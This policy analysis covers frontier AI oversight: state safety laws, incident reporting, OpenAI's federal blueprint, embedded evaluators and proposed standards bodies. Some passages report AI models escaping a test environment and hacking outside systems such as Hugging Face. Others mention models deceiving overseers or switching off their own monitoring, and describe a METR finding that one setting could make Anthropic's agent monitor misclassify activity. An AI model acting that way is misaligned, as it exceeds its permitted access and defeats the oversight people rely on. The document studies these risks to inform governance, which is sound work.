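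Only Illinois requires an audit. New York and California considered requiring outside assessment but dropped it. CSIS found that an early version of New York's RAISE Act included the requirement but met fierce opposition, and that California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. In both states, a large developer now only has to disclose how far it involved outside evaluators.

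Illinois's rules settle several points that the White House Accord left open. The auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer picks the auditor, and the audit covers compliance with the law's framework and disclosure rules, not whether a model is safe.

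New York and Illinois also bar large developers from building, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the costs. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the laws list the statement's contents as the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, with nothing about the safety of its models.

### SB 53 in its first year

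SB 53 is the only one of the three laws already in effect. It didn't cover a prominent incident in 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked outside systems, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that gap a mistake.

The gap comes from the definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four branches:

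- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, where "catastrophic" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

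A model that breaks into another company's database and copies its files could fall outside all four. It has injured nobody, may have caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and may not have deceived its developer. New York and Illinois use almost the same definition, so their 72-hour reporting rules wouldn't have required a report either. For cases like this one, the definition of an incident matters more than how quickly developers must report it.

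California has started to respond. In August, OpenAI itself said the state should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations, two years after vetoing a tougher bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On 18 November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

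The most detailed defence of the law's approach came the same month in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence lawmakers need. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, and the government checks their claims.

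A year after the law passed, much of that design was still unsettled. Ziosi and colleagues treat how detailed safety frameworks should be, which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports as open problems. They want California to get better at evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another works at Anthropic, which has to send them, so they know the system well but aren't distant observers of it.

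SB 53 is weaker on the "verify" half of "trust but verify". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute supports this reading, since it requires the emergency office to review incident reports but doesn't require audits or provide for inspections.

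### Does notification constrain anything?

Notification leaves the developer free to release the model, but it can still change what a careful developer does.

Telling governments before release can add time before a launch. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A company that schedules those weeks has time to act on what the testers find. But because the access is voluntary, the delay will probably be shortest when a rival is about to launch.

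Telling governments also creates a record. All three state laws prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers must also keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years. If a company's tests showed that a model could evade monitoring, but its published summary described the monitoring as reliable, the Attorney General could compare the two after an accident. Employees can alert officials before one happens. California and Illinois protect employees working on these risks who report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General. An OpenAI employee whose executives had dismissed a warning about such a danger could take it to the Attorney General, who can sue.

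The threat of a lawsuit is modest by itself. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. If a company thinks it has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is at most $200,000, which is trivial compared with the value of a major release. The company would worry more about bad publicity, or about officials with stronger powers under other laws.

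Those officials have to get the information first. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The provision doesn't mention the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, which are the most likely to describe a danger before anyone is hurt. New York's office may pass on both kinds of report. Neither state's list of recipients includes the hospitals, banks or other private bodies that might need a warning, so another agency would normally have to warn them.

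The office also needs staff who can understand what it receives. A summary showing that a model can sometimes disable its own monitoring is of little use to an official who can't judge the quality of the tests. New York and Illinois charge developers for the cost of running the states' systems, which gives them money for specialists. SB 53 has no such charge, but its emergency office must still produce yearly reports on the incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027. The reports will combine the incidents and omit the companies' names, so the public won't be able to tell which developer had a problem or whether it fixed it.

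## The case for making developers answer outside reviewers in public

A developer meets its duty to notify by sending a government office a summary of its risks, even if it does nothing about them. Under a comply-or-explain review, it would also have to answer outside reviewers in public, though it would keep the final decision.

### From British boardrooms to AI

The method comes from British corporate governance. In 1992, after a run of accounting scandals, a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury published a code of practice for the boards of listed companies. It recommended that every board have an audit committee with at least three non-executive directors. A company could do without one, but the London Stock Exchange required it to tell shareholders why. The committee preferred this to a statute because it thought boards might obey the letter of a law and ignore its spirit. The UK Corporate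 Governance Code, which grew out of the 1992 code, still works this way.

Comply-or-explain suits advice that is right for most companies but wrong for a few. The same problem arises in AI, where testing methods are new and a sensible recommendation can be a mistake for a particular model. Suppose a reviewer recommends a filter on questions about viruses, and the developer finds that it also blocks ordinary vaccine research. Under this approach, the developer can decline the filter, publish the evidence and describe what it will do instead.

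A full version for AI needs four parts:

- a recommendation specific enough for outsiders to tell whether the developer followed it;
- a deadline for the developer's answer, preferably before the release;
- a published answer to each recommendation, including those the developer rejects;
- someone who judges whether the answer is good enough.

In Britain, shareholders judge the explanations, and they can vote against the directors or sell their shares if they find one weak. They are less suited to judging an AI developer, because a release that endangers the public may be very profitable for them. A regulator, a court or the original reviewer would have more reason to object.

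The answer should also have to meet a minimum standard. The Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the UK code, has asked companies to explain the background to any departure from it, give a clear rationale and describe the steps they have taken to reduce the added risk. A developer that wrote only "we considered this recommendation and remain confident in our safeguards" would not meet that standard.

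The earlier illustrative figures show why the quality of the answer matters. A public refusal cost the developer 30, which raised its total cost to 110 and stopped a release worth 100. Suppose the developer can answer in two vague sentences and black out the finding. Few readers will understand what it refused to do, and the cost of refusing might fall from 30 to 10. The total would then be 90, so the developer would release the model.

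### OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law

The clearest proposal of this kind comes from a developer. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a blueprint for federal legislation, dated 2 June, the same day as President Trump's order on voluntary early access. OpenAI asked Congress to make evaluation compulsory for the most capable models. The process would run as follows:

1. Before a public release, the developer submits the model to CAISI.
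2. CAISI assesses what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains once the model is in use.
3. CAISI recommends mitigations, which are measures to lower the risk. It has no power to approve or block the release.
4. The developer decides whether to release, and publishes CAISI's findings and how it responded to them.
5. If CAISI misses a deadline set by law, the developer may release the model without penalty.

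Later versions of a model would need a new evaluation only if they crossed set thresholds, so a developer could still ship small updates quickly.

OpenAI argues that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules for AI. It points out that the federal government has resources no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence and expertise in nuclear and biological defence. But it doesn't want a "single institutional gatekeeper", and would leave developers free to bring in other evaluators before or alongside CAISI. This division of labour is reasonable if CAISI knows more about the threats and the developer knows more about the model, but it is less reassuring if they agree on the facts and disagree about how much risk the public should bear.

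OpenAI's blueprint is strong on the recommendation but weaker on the other three parts of a full version. It proposes a legal deadline for CAISI's evaluation but not for the developer's answer, so a developer might publish its response weeks after the release, when the public can no longer influence the decision. Disclosing "how they responded" also requires less than giving reasons for each refusal. If CAISI made ten recommendations, a developer could describe the seven it adopted and say little about the other three.

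OpenAI doesn't name anyone to judge the answers either. It wants "enforceable consequences" for companies that fail in their transparency, reporting and safety obligations. Those would presumably apply to a company that published nothing, but one that published a bad reason might have met its obligation. Congress could fill these gaps with a few sentences requiring an answer to every recommendation before release and letting CAISI publish a reply.

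The compulsory evaluation covers only public release. For models that a company uses internally, OpenAI proposes periodic assessments by private organisations that CAISI has certified. The assessments would cover internal deployments, security, monitoring and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The findings would go to CAISI to inform policymakers, but the developer would have no matching duty to publish a response. A company could therefore use a model extensively in-house before it had to respond publicly.

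The government would have one practical way to put pressure on developers. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that released a model after CAISI missed its deadline could lose government customers until someone evaluated it, so the developer would have a reason to want the evaluation finished. This would not push the developer to answer CAISI's criticisms well, because a model that CAISI had criticised would still have been evaluated.

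### What happens when CAISI runs out of time

The most detailed criticism comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary with the same title as the blueprint, Khan (2026) argues that the compulsory evaluation binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Whenever it fell behind, the developer could go ahead once the deadline passed.

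CAISI could miss a deadline even if it had enough capacity for the year's releases. Suppose the law gives it 60 days to evaluate a model, each evaluation takes 40, and it can run two at once. It could finish about 18 evaluations a year, enough for 12 evenly spaced releases. But if three rivals submit models on the same day, CAISI finishes two evaluations on day 40 and the third on day 80. The third developer may release its model on day 60, with no findings to publish and no recommendations to answer. Developers often launch within days of one another, so such queues are likely, and a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could submit its model when CAISI was busiest.

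OpenAI has a good reason for the deadline. Without it, a cut to CAISI's budget could stop every covered release in the country, because the agency could delay releases indefinitely even though it has no power to block them. Congress could keep the deadline and still preserve the duty to answer. For instance, the developer could release on day 60 but have to respond publicly within two weeks of receiving any late findings.

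OpenAI also anticipates the capacity problem. Its blueprint would make CAISI permanent and give it flexible hiring rules, competitive salaries and access to classified computing. Compulsory evaluations would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. Khan worries about the interim, because the blueprint also asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Congress could do that in a single vote, while building CAISI could take years. If the override took effect first, California's law would lapse before the federal system worked. OpenAI's text has the override follow a "comprehensive" federal framework, so the danger depends on whether Congress considers the framework complete when it passes the law or when CAISI can carry out the evaluations.

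Khan also questions developers' control over the published record. Under the blueprint, a developer would write its own transparency report and decide what to remove to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, categories Khan considers broad enough to cover almost anything. The annual audit wouldn't solve this, because the auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework, not whether it had redacted too much. Khan suggests filing a full confidential copy with a regulator and naming someone to settle disputes over redactions. The same measures would help with developers' answers to CAISI, since nobody can judge a developer's reason for refusing a recommendation without seeing the finding behind it.

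### Evaluators inside the companies

CAISI would mostly see a model shortly before release. An embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, can see how the company trains, monitors and uses its models. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have long placed inspectors on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a GovAI paper, proposes doing the same at AI developers. It traces the practice in AI to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents.

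That evaluator found that changing one setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, making the monitors much less likely to check it. Charnock and colleagues recount that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only send the model questions from outside would have had little chance of finding it.

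In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

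In September, the chief executives of both companies made larger promises. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators, and Sam Altman then pledged "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described evaluators who could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. On 15 October, the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. METR has six people on site, using company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal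 AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, which it named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped", meaning limited to agreed areas.
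- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring as well.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

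OpenAI's version falls short of what Altman pledged. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. It also sees selected tests and a large number of transcripts. It may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House Accord but looks like a retreat from Altman's stronger promise.

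Access to staff has drawn the sharpest complaints. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about management would have good reason not to contact the team. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

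### What embedded evaluators may publish

The right to publish separates these arrangements from private consulting. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic without a company veto. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes. How much the public sees depends on how narrowly Anthropic defines "sensitive".

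At OpenAI, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may decline, and Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

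Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because outside scrutiny is most useful while a company is still deciding what to do with a model. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its overseers, the public wouldn't read about it in the report. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

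Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have promised to answer what its embedded evaluators find. In September, OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That gives it a chance to comply but doesn't require it to explain a refusal. These arrangements are therefore published advice and fall short of comply-or-explain. A reader may learn that METR recommended a change but not why the company refused it.

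OpenAI's terms come closest to comply-or-explain on access. Transluce will report what it asked to see, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This will make OpenAI's refusals public, though not necessarily its reasons. OpenAI could extend the practice to recommendations without giving up any control over releases. It has already proposed that federal law require developers to disclose how they responded to CAISI's findings.

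### What a stronger version would require

In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum set five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation, none of which requires a company to respond to the findings. Besides the rules on ownership, payment and editorial control that apply to any outside assessor, the Forum wants evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, private conversations with relevant staff, protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. The Forum says redactions should be limited in time and protect only specified interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

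Charnock and colleagues go further. They organise the design of an embedded assessment around seven questions:

1. Which systems and practices can evaluators examine?
2. How do they gather information?
3. How long does the assessment last?
4. When does it take place?
5. What terms govern it?
6. How do the findings become public?
7. Where do serious concerns go next?

The table compares their recommendations with the Forum's conditions and with Transluce's pilot, for which the terms are unusually clear.

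| | AI Evaluator Forum | Charnock and colleagues | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | Equal to that of staff doing similar work; the developer gives the evaluator reasons for any refusal | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Duration | No minimum | Continuous, with reports at least every three months | Six weeks, with a broader assessment intended in early 2027 |
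| Redaction | Time-limited and only for specified interests | A narrow right; the evaluator states whether redactions affect the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information; nothing published on internal-only models |
| Escalation | Prompt, unfiltered contact with the board | A senior employee, then the board or another oversight body; a government body in serious cases as the practice matures | OpenAI's contact, then executives and the board's safety committee |
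| Developer's answer | Not required | A public report on which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan and progress updates | Not required |

The last row brings the GovAI proposal close to comply-or-explain. The developer would publish a list of the recommendations it intends to adopt, and the evaluator's next quarterly report would list those the developer had not yet addressed. A reader could compare the two lists to see what the developer had refused. The developer would still not have to explain each refusal, so a law or contract based on the proposal should require it to.

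Continuous assessment matters here too, because Transluce's team could finish its six weeks before OpenAI has acted on any of its recommendations. An evaluator who is still on site three months later can test whether a promised fix works, or report that the company never made it.

The escalation procedure determines who hears about a refusal. Charnock and colleagues set out four options, in ascending order: no formal procedure, or escalation to a senior employee responsible for safety, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body. They want a named senior employee to be formally accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns to go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, evaluators would take particularly serious concerns to government if the company's own governance had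 failed.

Transluce can already take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, which it can also approach directly. But this procedure covers only the conditions of its work. If Transluce gets all the access it wants and OpenAI then ignores its findings, the committee will have the unredacted report but no stated duty to respond. The committee is more independent than the executives but belongs to the same organisation. A government office would be more independent still, but it would need some power of its own to act on the findings.

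Exit clauses, an option raised in the GovAI paper, would undo much of this. Charnock and colleagues mention that these clauses could ease developers' worries about legal and reputational damage by letting them withdraw before an evaluator publishes. A company could then invite scrutiny, see the draft and leave if it was unfavorable. Such a clause would be hard to reconcile with the paper's own call for quarterly reports. A comply-or-explain system couldn't include one, because the developer could avoid answering a recommendation by withdrawing before it was published.

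### Whether the reviewers are independent enough

A public answer to a weak recommendation is of little use, and an evaluator who needs the company's goodwill may recommend too little. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for its work and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture also sells Anthropic's products. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. In its letter, the Forum asks companies not to use evaluators with which they do other significant business, and Accenture appears to be such an evaluator for Anthropic.

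Transluce avoids that problem by taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must still approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which suggests some independence, but it is unusual for an outside assessor to have a client that might buy it.

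*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the Forum's members, pointing to staff who move between AI companies, charities and evaluation groups, many of which rely on the same donors. The Forum has a longer standard, AEF-1, that sets conditions for independent evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 also can't stop a company from using future access as leverage, so an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften a report even if nobody pays for it.

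These ties don't show that any particular evaluation is biased, and people who understand frontier models well have often worked for the companies that build them. Some of the conflicts have known remedies. Charnock and colleagues note that certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Reviewers' dependence on the developer for future access is harder to remove while the developer chooses its own reviewers. A law could have a public body assign reviewers, or guarantee their access for several years whatever they publish.

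## The case for releasing only after outside sign-off

Under a comply-or-explain review, a developer can release a model even if it gives its reviewers a poor explanation. Supporters of conditional sign-off want the release to wait until someone with no stake in it confirms that the model has passed specified tests. Failing those tests would be the only ground for refusal, so developers would know in advance what could delay a launch.

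### Why wait, and why limit the grounds

A developer profits from releasing a model, while other people bear much of the risk. In the earlier illustrative example, a developer released a model worth 150 to it despite an expected loss to the public of 400. A required test would stop that release even if a rival's launch made it more valuable to the developer. The test also applies to every developer, so a company that spends a month fixing its safeguards doesn't fall a month behind a competitor that skipped the work.

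The case for limiting the grounds for refusal is that a reviewer who can refuse for any reason may refuse for a bad one. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5. In June 2026, the US government suspended access to the model after another company reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's guardrails. Sexton writes that officials had no systematic evaluation showing that Fable was riskier than other models, and that they later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. With a published test, Anthropic would have known what to fix, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable, would have faced the same test.

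In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) also worries about political control. Gadinis argues that since a Supreme Court ruling in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president, and an AI regulator would too. The alternative is for an independent board to write a standard and outside auditors to check that companies meet it. Accounting has worked this way since 2001, when the members of the international standards board gave up their ties to accounting firms and began to draw salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Sign-off could work the same way, with the release waiting until the auditor confirms that the company meets the standard.

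If the grounds for refusal are narrow, a reviewer has to sign even after noticing a danger that the tests don't cover, such as a model's ability to switch off its own monitoring. Lawmakers could add "any other serious risk" to the list, but then developers would again face a refusal they couldn't predict.

### Hassabis's standards body

The best-known proposal comes from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for a US standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is an industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. The AI version would work as follows:

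1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". Models from any country could qualify, including open models, which anyone can download. Less capable models would be exempt.
2. Developers voluntarily share their frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around guardrails. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
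4. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the US.
5. After release, developers work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities.

The scheme's first three steps combine notification and advice, much like the voluntary access in President Trump's June order. The fourth step requires sign-off. Hassabis thinks this step could follow quickly but doesn't say who would decide whether the tests were ready. If developers had to agree that they were, they could delay the compulsory stage indefinitely.

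Developers would also strongly influence the early tests, because the body would write them in consultation with the companies. Hassabis wants it to develop its own secret tests eventually, so that companies can't train their models to do well on the exact questions. The body would update its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first.

### The pass mark, the deadline and appeals

Hassabis doesn't set a pass mark, and choosing one is harder than it sounds. Suppose the body gives each model 50 tasks involved in making a biological weapon, drawn at random from a large pool, and fails any model that completes more than 10 (20%). A model that can complete 18% of the whole pool is under that limit, but it would still fail about 28% of the time by chance. A more dangerous model that can complete 25% of the pool would pass about 26% of the time. If its developer could submit it three times with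 fresh tasks, it would have about a 60% chance of passing at least once.

Longer tests would reduce both kinds of error, but the body would still need to set a rule on retakes and decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. If a model failed with them off and passed with them on, the decision would depend on how much the body trusted the safeguards to survive an attack.

There is also no default rule for a late review. A requirement to pass implies that the release waits for as long as the tests take, while a 30-day review period suggests that the developer can plan a launch date. If the body hasn't finished by day 30, the two conflict. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would let the developer go ahead. FINRA's rules offer a compromise. FINRA has 180 days to decide on a firm's membership application. Missing that deadline neither approves nor rejects the application,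 but the firm can ask FINRA's board to order a decision.

Hassabis doesn't mention appeals. A broker can challenge a FINRA penalty before an internal council, then the SEC and then a federal court, but if an AI developer took a year to win its case, its model would be outdated. An AI body would need a much faster procedure, such as having a second team repeat the disputed test within a week. It would also have to decide whether anyone could appeal against a pass, because if only developers could appeal, every appeal would be in favour of release.

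In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that companies would pay for the body that judges them, as banks paid the credit-rating agencies whose ratings lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit this conflict of interest by requiring more public governors than industry ones. Nguyen and colleagues would go further by keeping industry money out of the writing of safety standards, while letting companies pay for shared testing tools. They would also require companies to commit funding and model access for several years, so that companies could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

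Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the science is ready for a simple pass-or-fail judgment of a model. Benchmarks become less useful over time, and certifying one version of a model provides little assurance about the next. They would instead have the outside body certify a developer's testing and monitoring processes. That would suit models that change every few weeks, but it is a weaker condition for release, since a company with excellent processes can still build a dangerous model.

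### From federal oversight to an industry body

Within days of Hassabis's proposal, the Trump administration was considering a similar independent regulator, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. In September, OpenAI confirmed it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, and the three companies reportedly decided to go ahead without government oversight. They hope to launch a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

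The authority would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but the companies have not specified any enforcement powers. This is a big change from Hassabis's plan. Only a government can require developers to pass a test before selling in the US. A private body could bind its members by contract, and perhaps fine or expel them, but a developer that expected to fail could leave or refuse to join.

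Competitors object to who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). The concern is more serious for a sign-off than for advice, because a company that helped write the tests could delay a rival's product. If a test cost $5 million to prepare for, Google could easily afford it, but the expense might keep a smaller developer out of the market. Hassabis would put independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, but this helps only if they can outvote the large companies.

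### Third Way's compulsory version

Sexton would make vetting compulsory from the start, because a developer can leave a voluntary scheme at any time. Before a frontier release, an independent evaluator would have to answer the question "Is this model safe to release?", and a model that failed could not be released. This condition is much broader than a list of tests, so it would let a reviewer act on an unexpected danger but give up some of the predictability that Sexton wants.

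Sexton would limit the damage from mistakes by making decisions to block or release a model time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible. A block might last 60 days, for example, after which the reviewer would have to renew it with fresh evidence or allow the release. Sexton doesn't set a period or say what happens when it ends. Reversing an approval can be harder than lifting a block, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, although a company can withdraw one that runs on its own servers. Sexton would also give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure the first access to new models, which could expose a mistaken approval before the public release.

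Sexton suggests two possible reviewers. One is CAISI, which could use classified information easily but might be slow and open to pressure from the White House. Its budget of $15 million is also too small, and Sexton wants Congress to raise it to at least $100 million a year. The other is a government-licensed private auditor, known as an independent verification organisation. Such auditors might be quicker and less exposed to political pressure, but because developers would pay them, they could end up approving whatever developers submit.

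Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have already included these private auditors in a bill, the FRONTIER Act, and in their earlier draft of a Great American AI Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. But Sexton points out that neither text requires anyone to decide, before a release, whether to block it. A model could therefore reach the public without sign-off from the auditor or the government.

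Hassabis and Sexton differ mainly on what to do while the tests are immature. A compulsory test with the error rates in the example above would hold back some harmless models and give some dangerous ones an official pass. A voluntary period would give the body time to find such errors, but the developers most likely to fail could opt out. Congress could combine the two by requiring developers to submit their models from the start but to pass only later, so that the body could learn from every frontier model.

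### What developers have accepted

Anthropic has called for governments to have the power to block releases, but the arrangements developers have entered into give outsiders less authority. Four of them come closest to outside sign-off.

| Arrangement | Is the body outside the developer? | Must a release wait for it? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board | Partly: OpenAI shared it with Microsoft | Yes, above a capability threshold, on the terms published in 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft |
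| Expert panel on artificial general intelligence | Yes, on the terms announced in 2025 | No | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | No: its members are OpenAI directors | No, but it can halt one | OpenAI, within its undertakings to two attorneys general |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Debatable: Anthropic created it, but the trustees hold no company stock | Not normally | Depends on the power; the board can remove some |

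In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) described the Deployment Safety Board it shared with Microsoft. Either company needed the board's approval before it could deploy a model whose capabilities exceeded a set level. The board dealt only with deployment, not with whether to train a model. Microsoft added in its own summit statement that the companies had set up the process in 2021 and defined the thresholds together. Before a review, their teams prepared detailed records of how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. By the time of the summit, the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

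On paper this was a real sign-off, since OpenAI needed approval from a body it didn't fully control before a release. But Microsoft was hardly a neutral judge. It was a major investor in OpenAI and used its models in products such as the Bing search engine, so it stood to gain from most of the releases it reviewed.

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising an investigation by The New Yorker. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the incident in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said that the model didn't present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed safety processes it knew people were "following reliably", as quoted in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The board depended on both companies' willingness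 to wait for its clearance, and no third party could make them wait.

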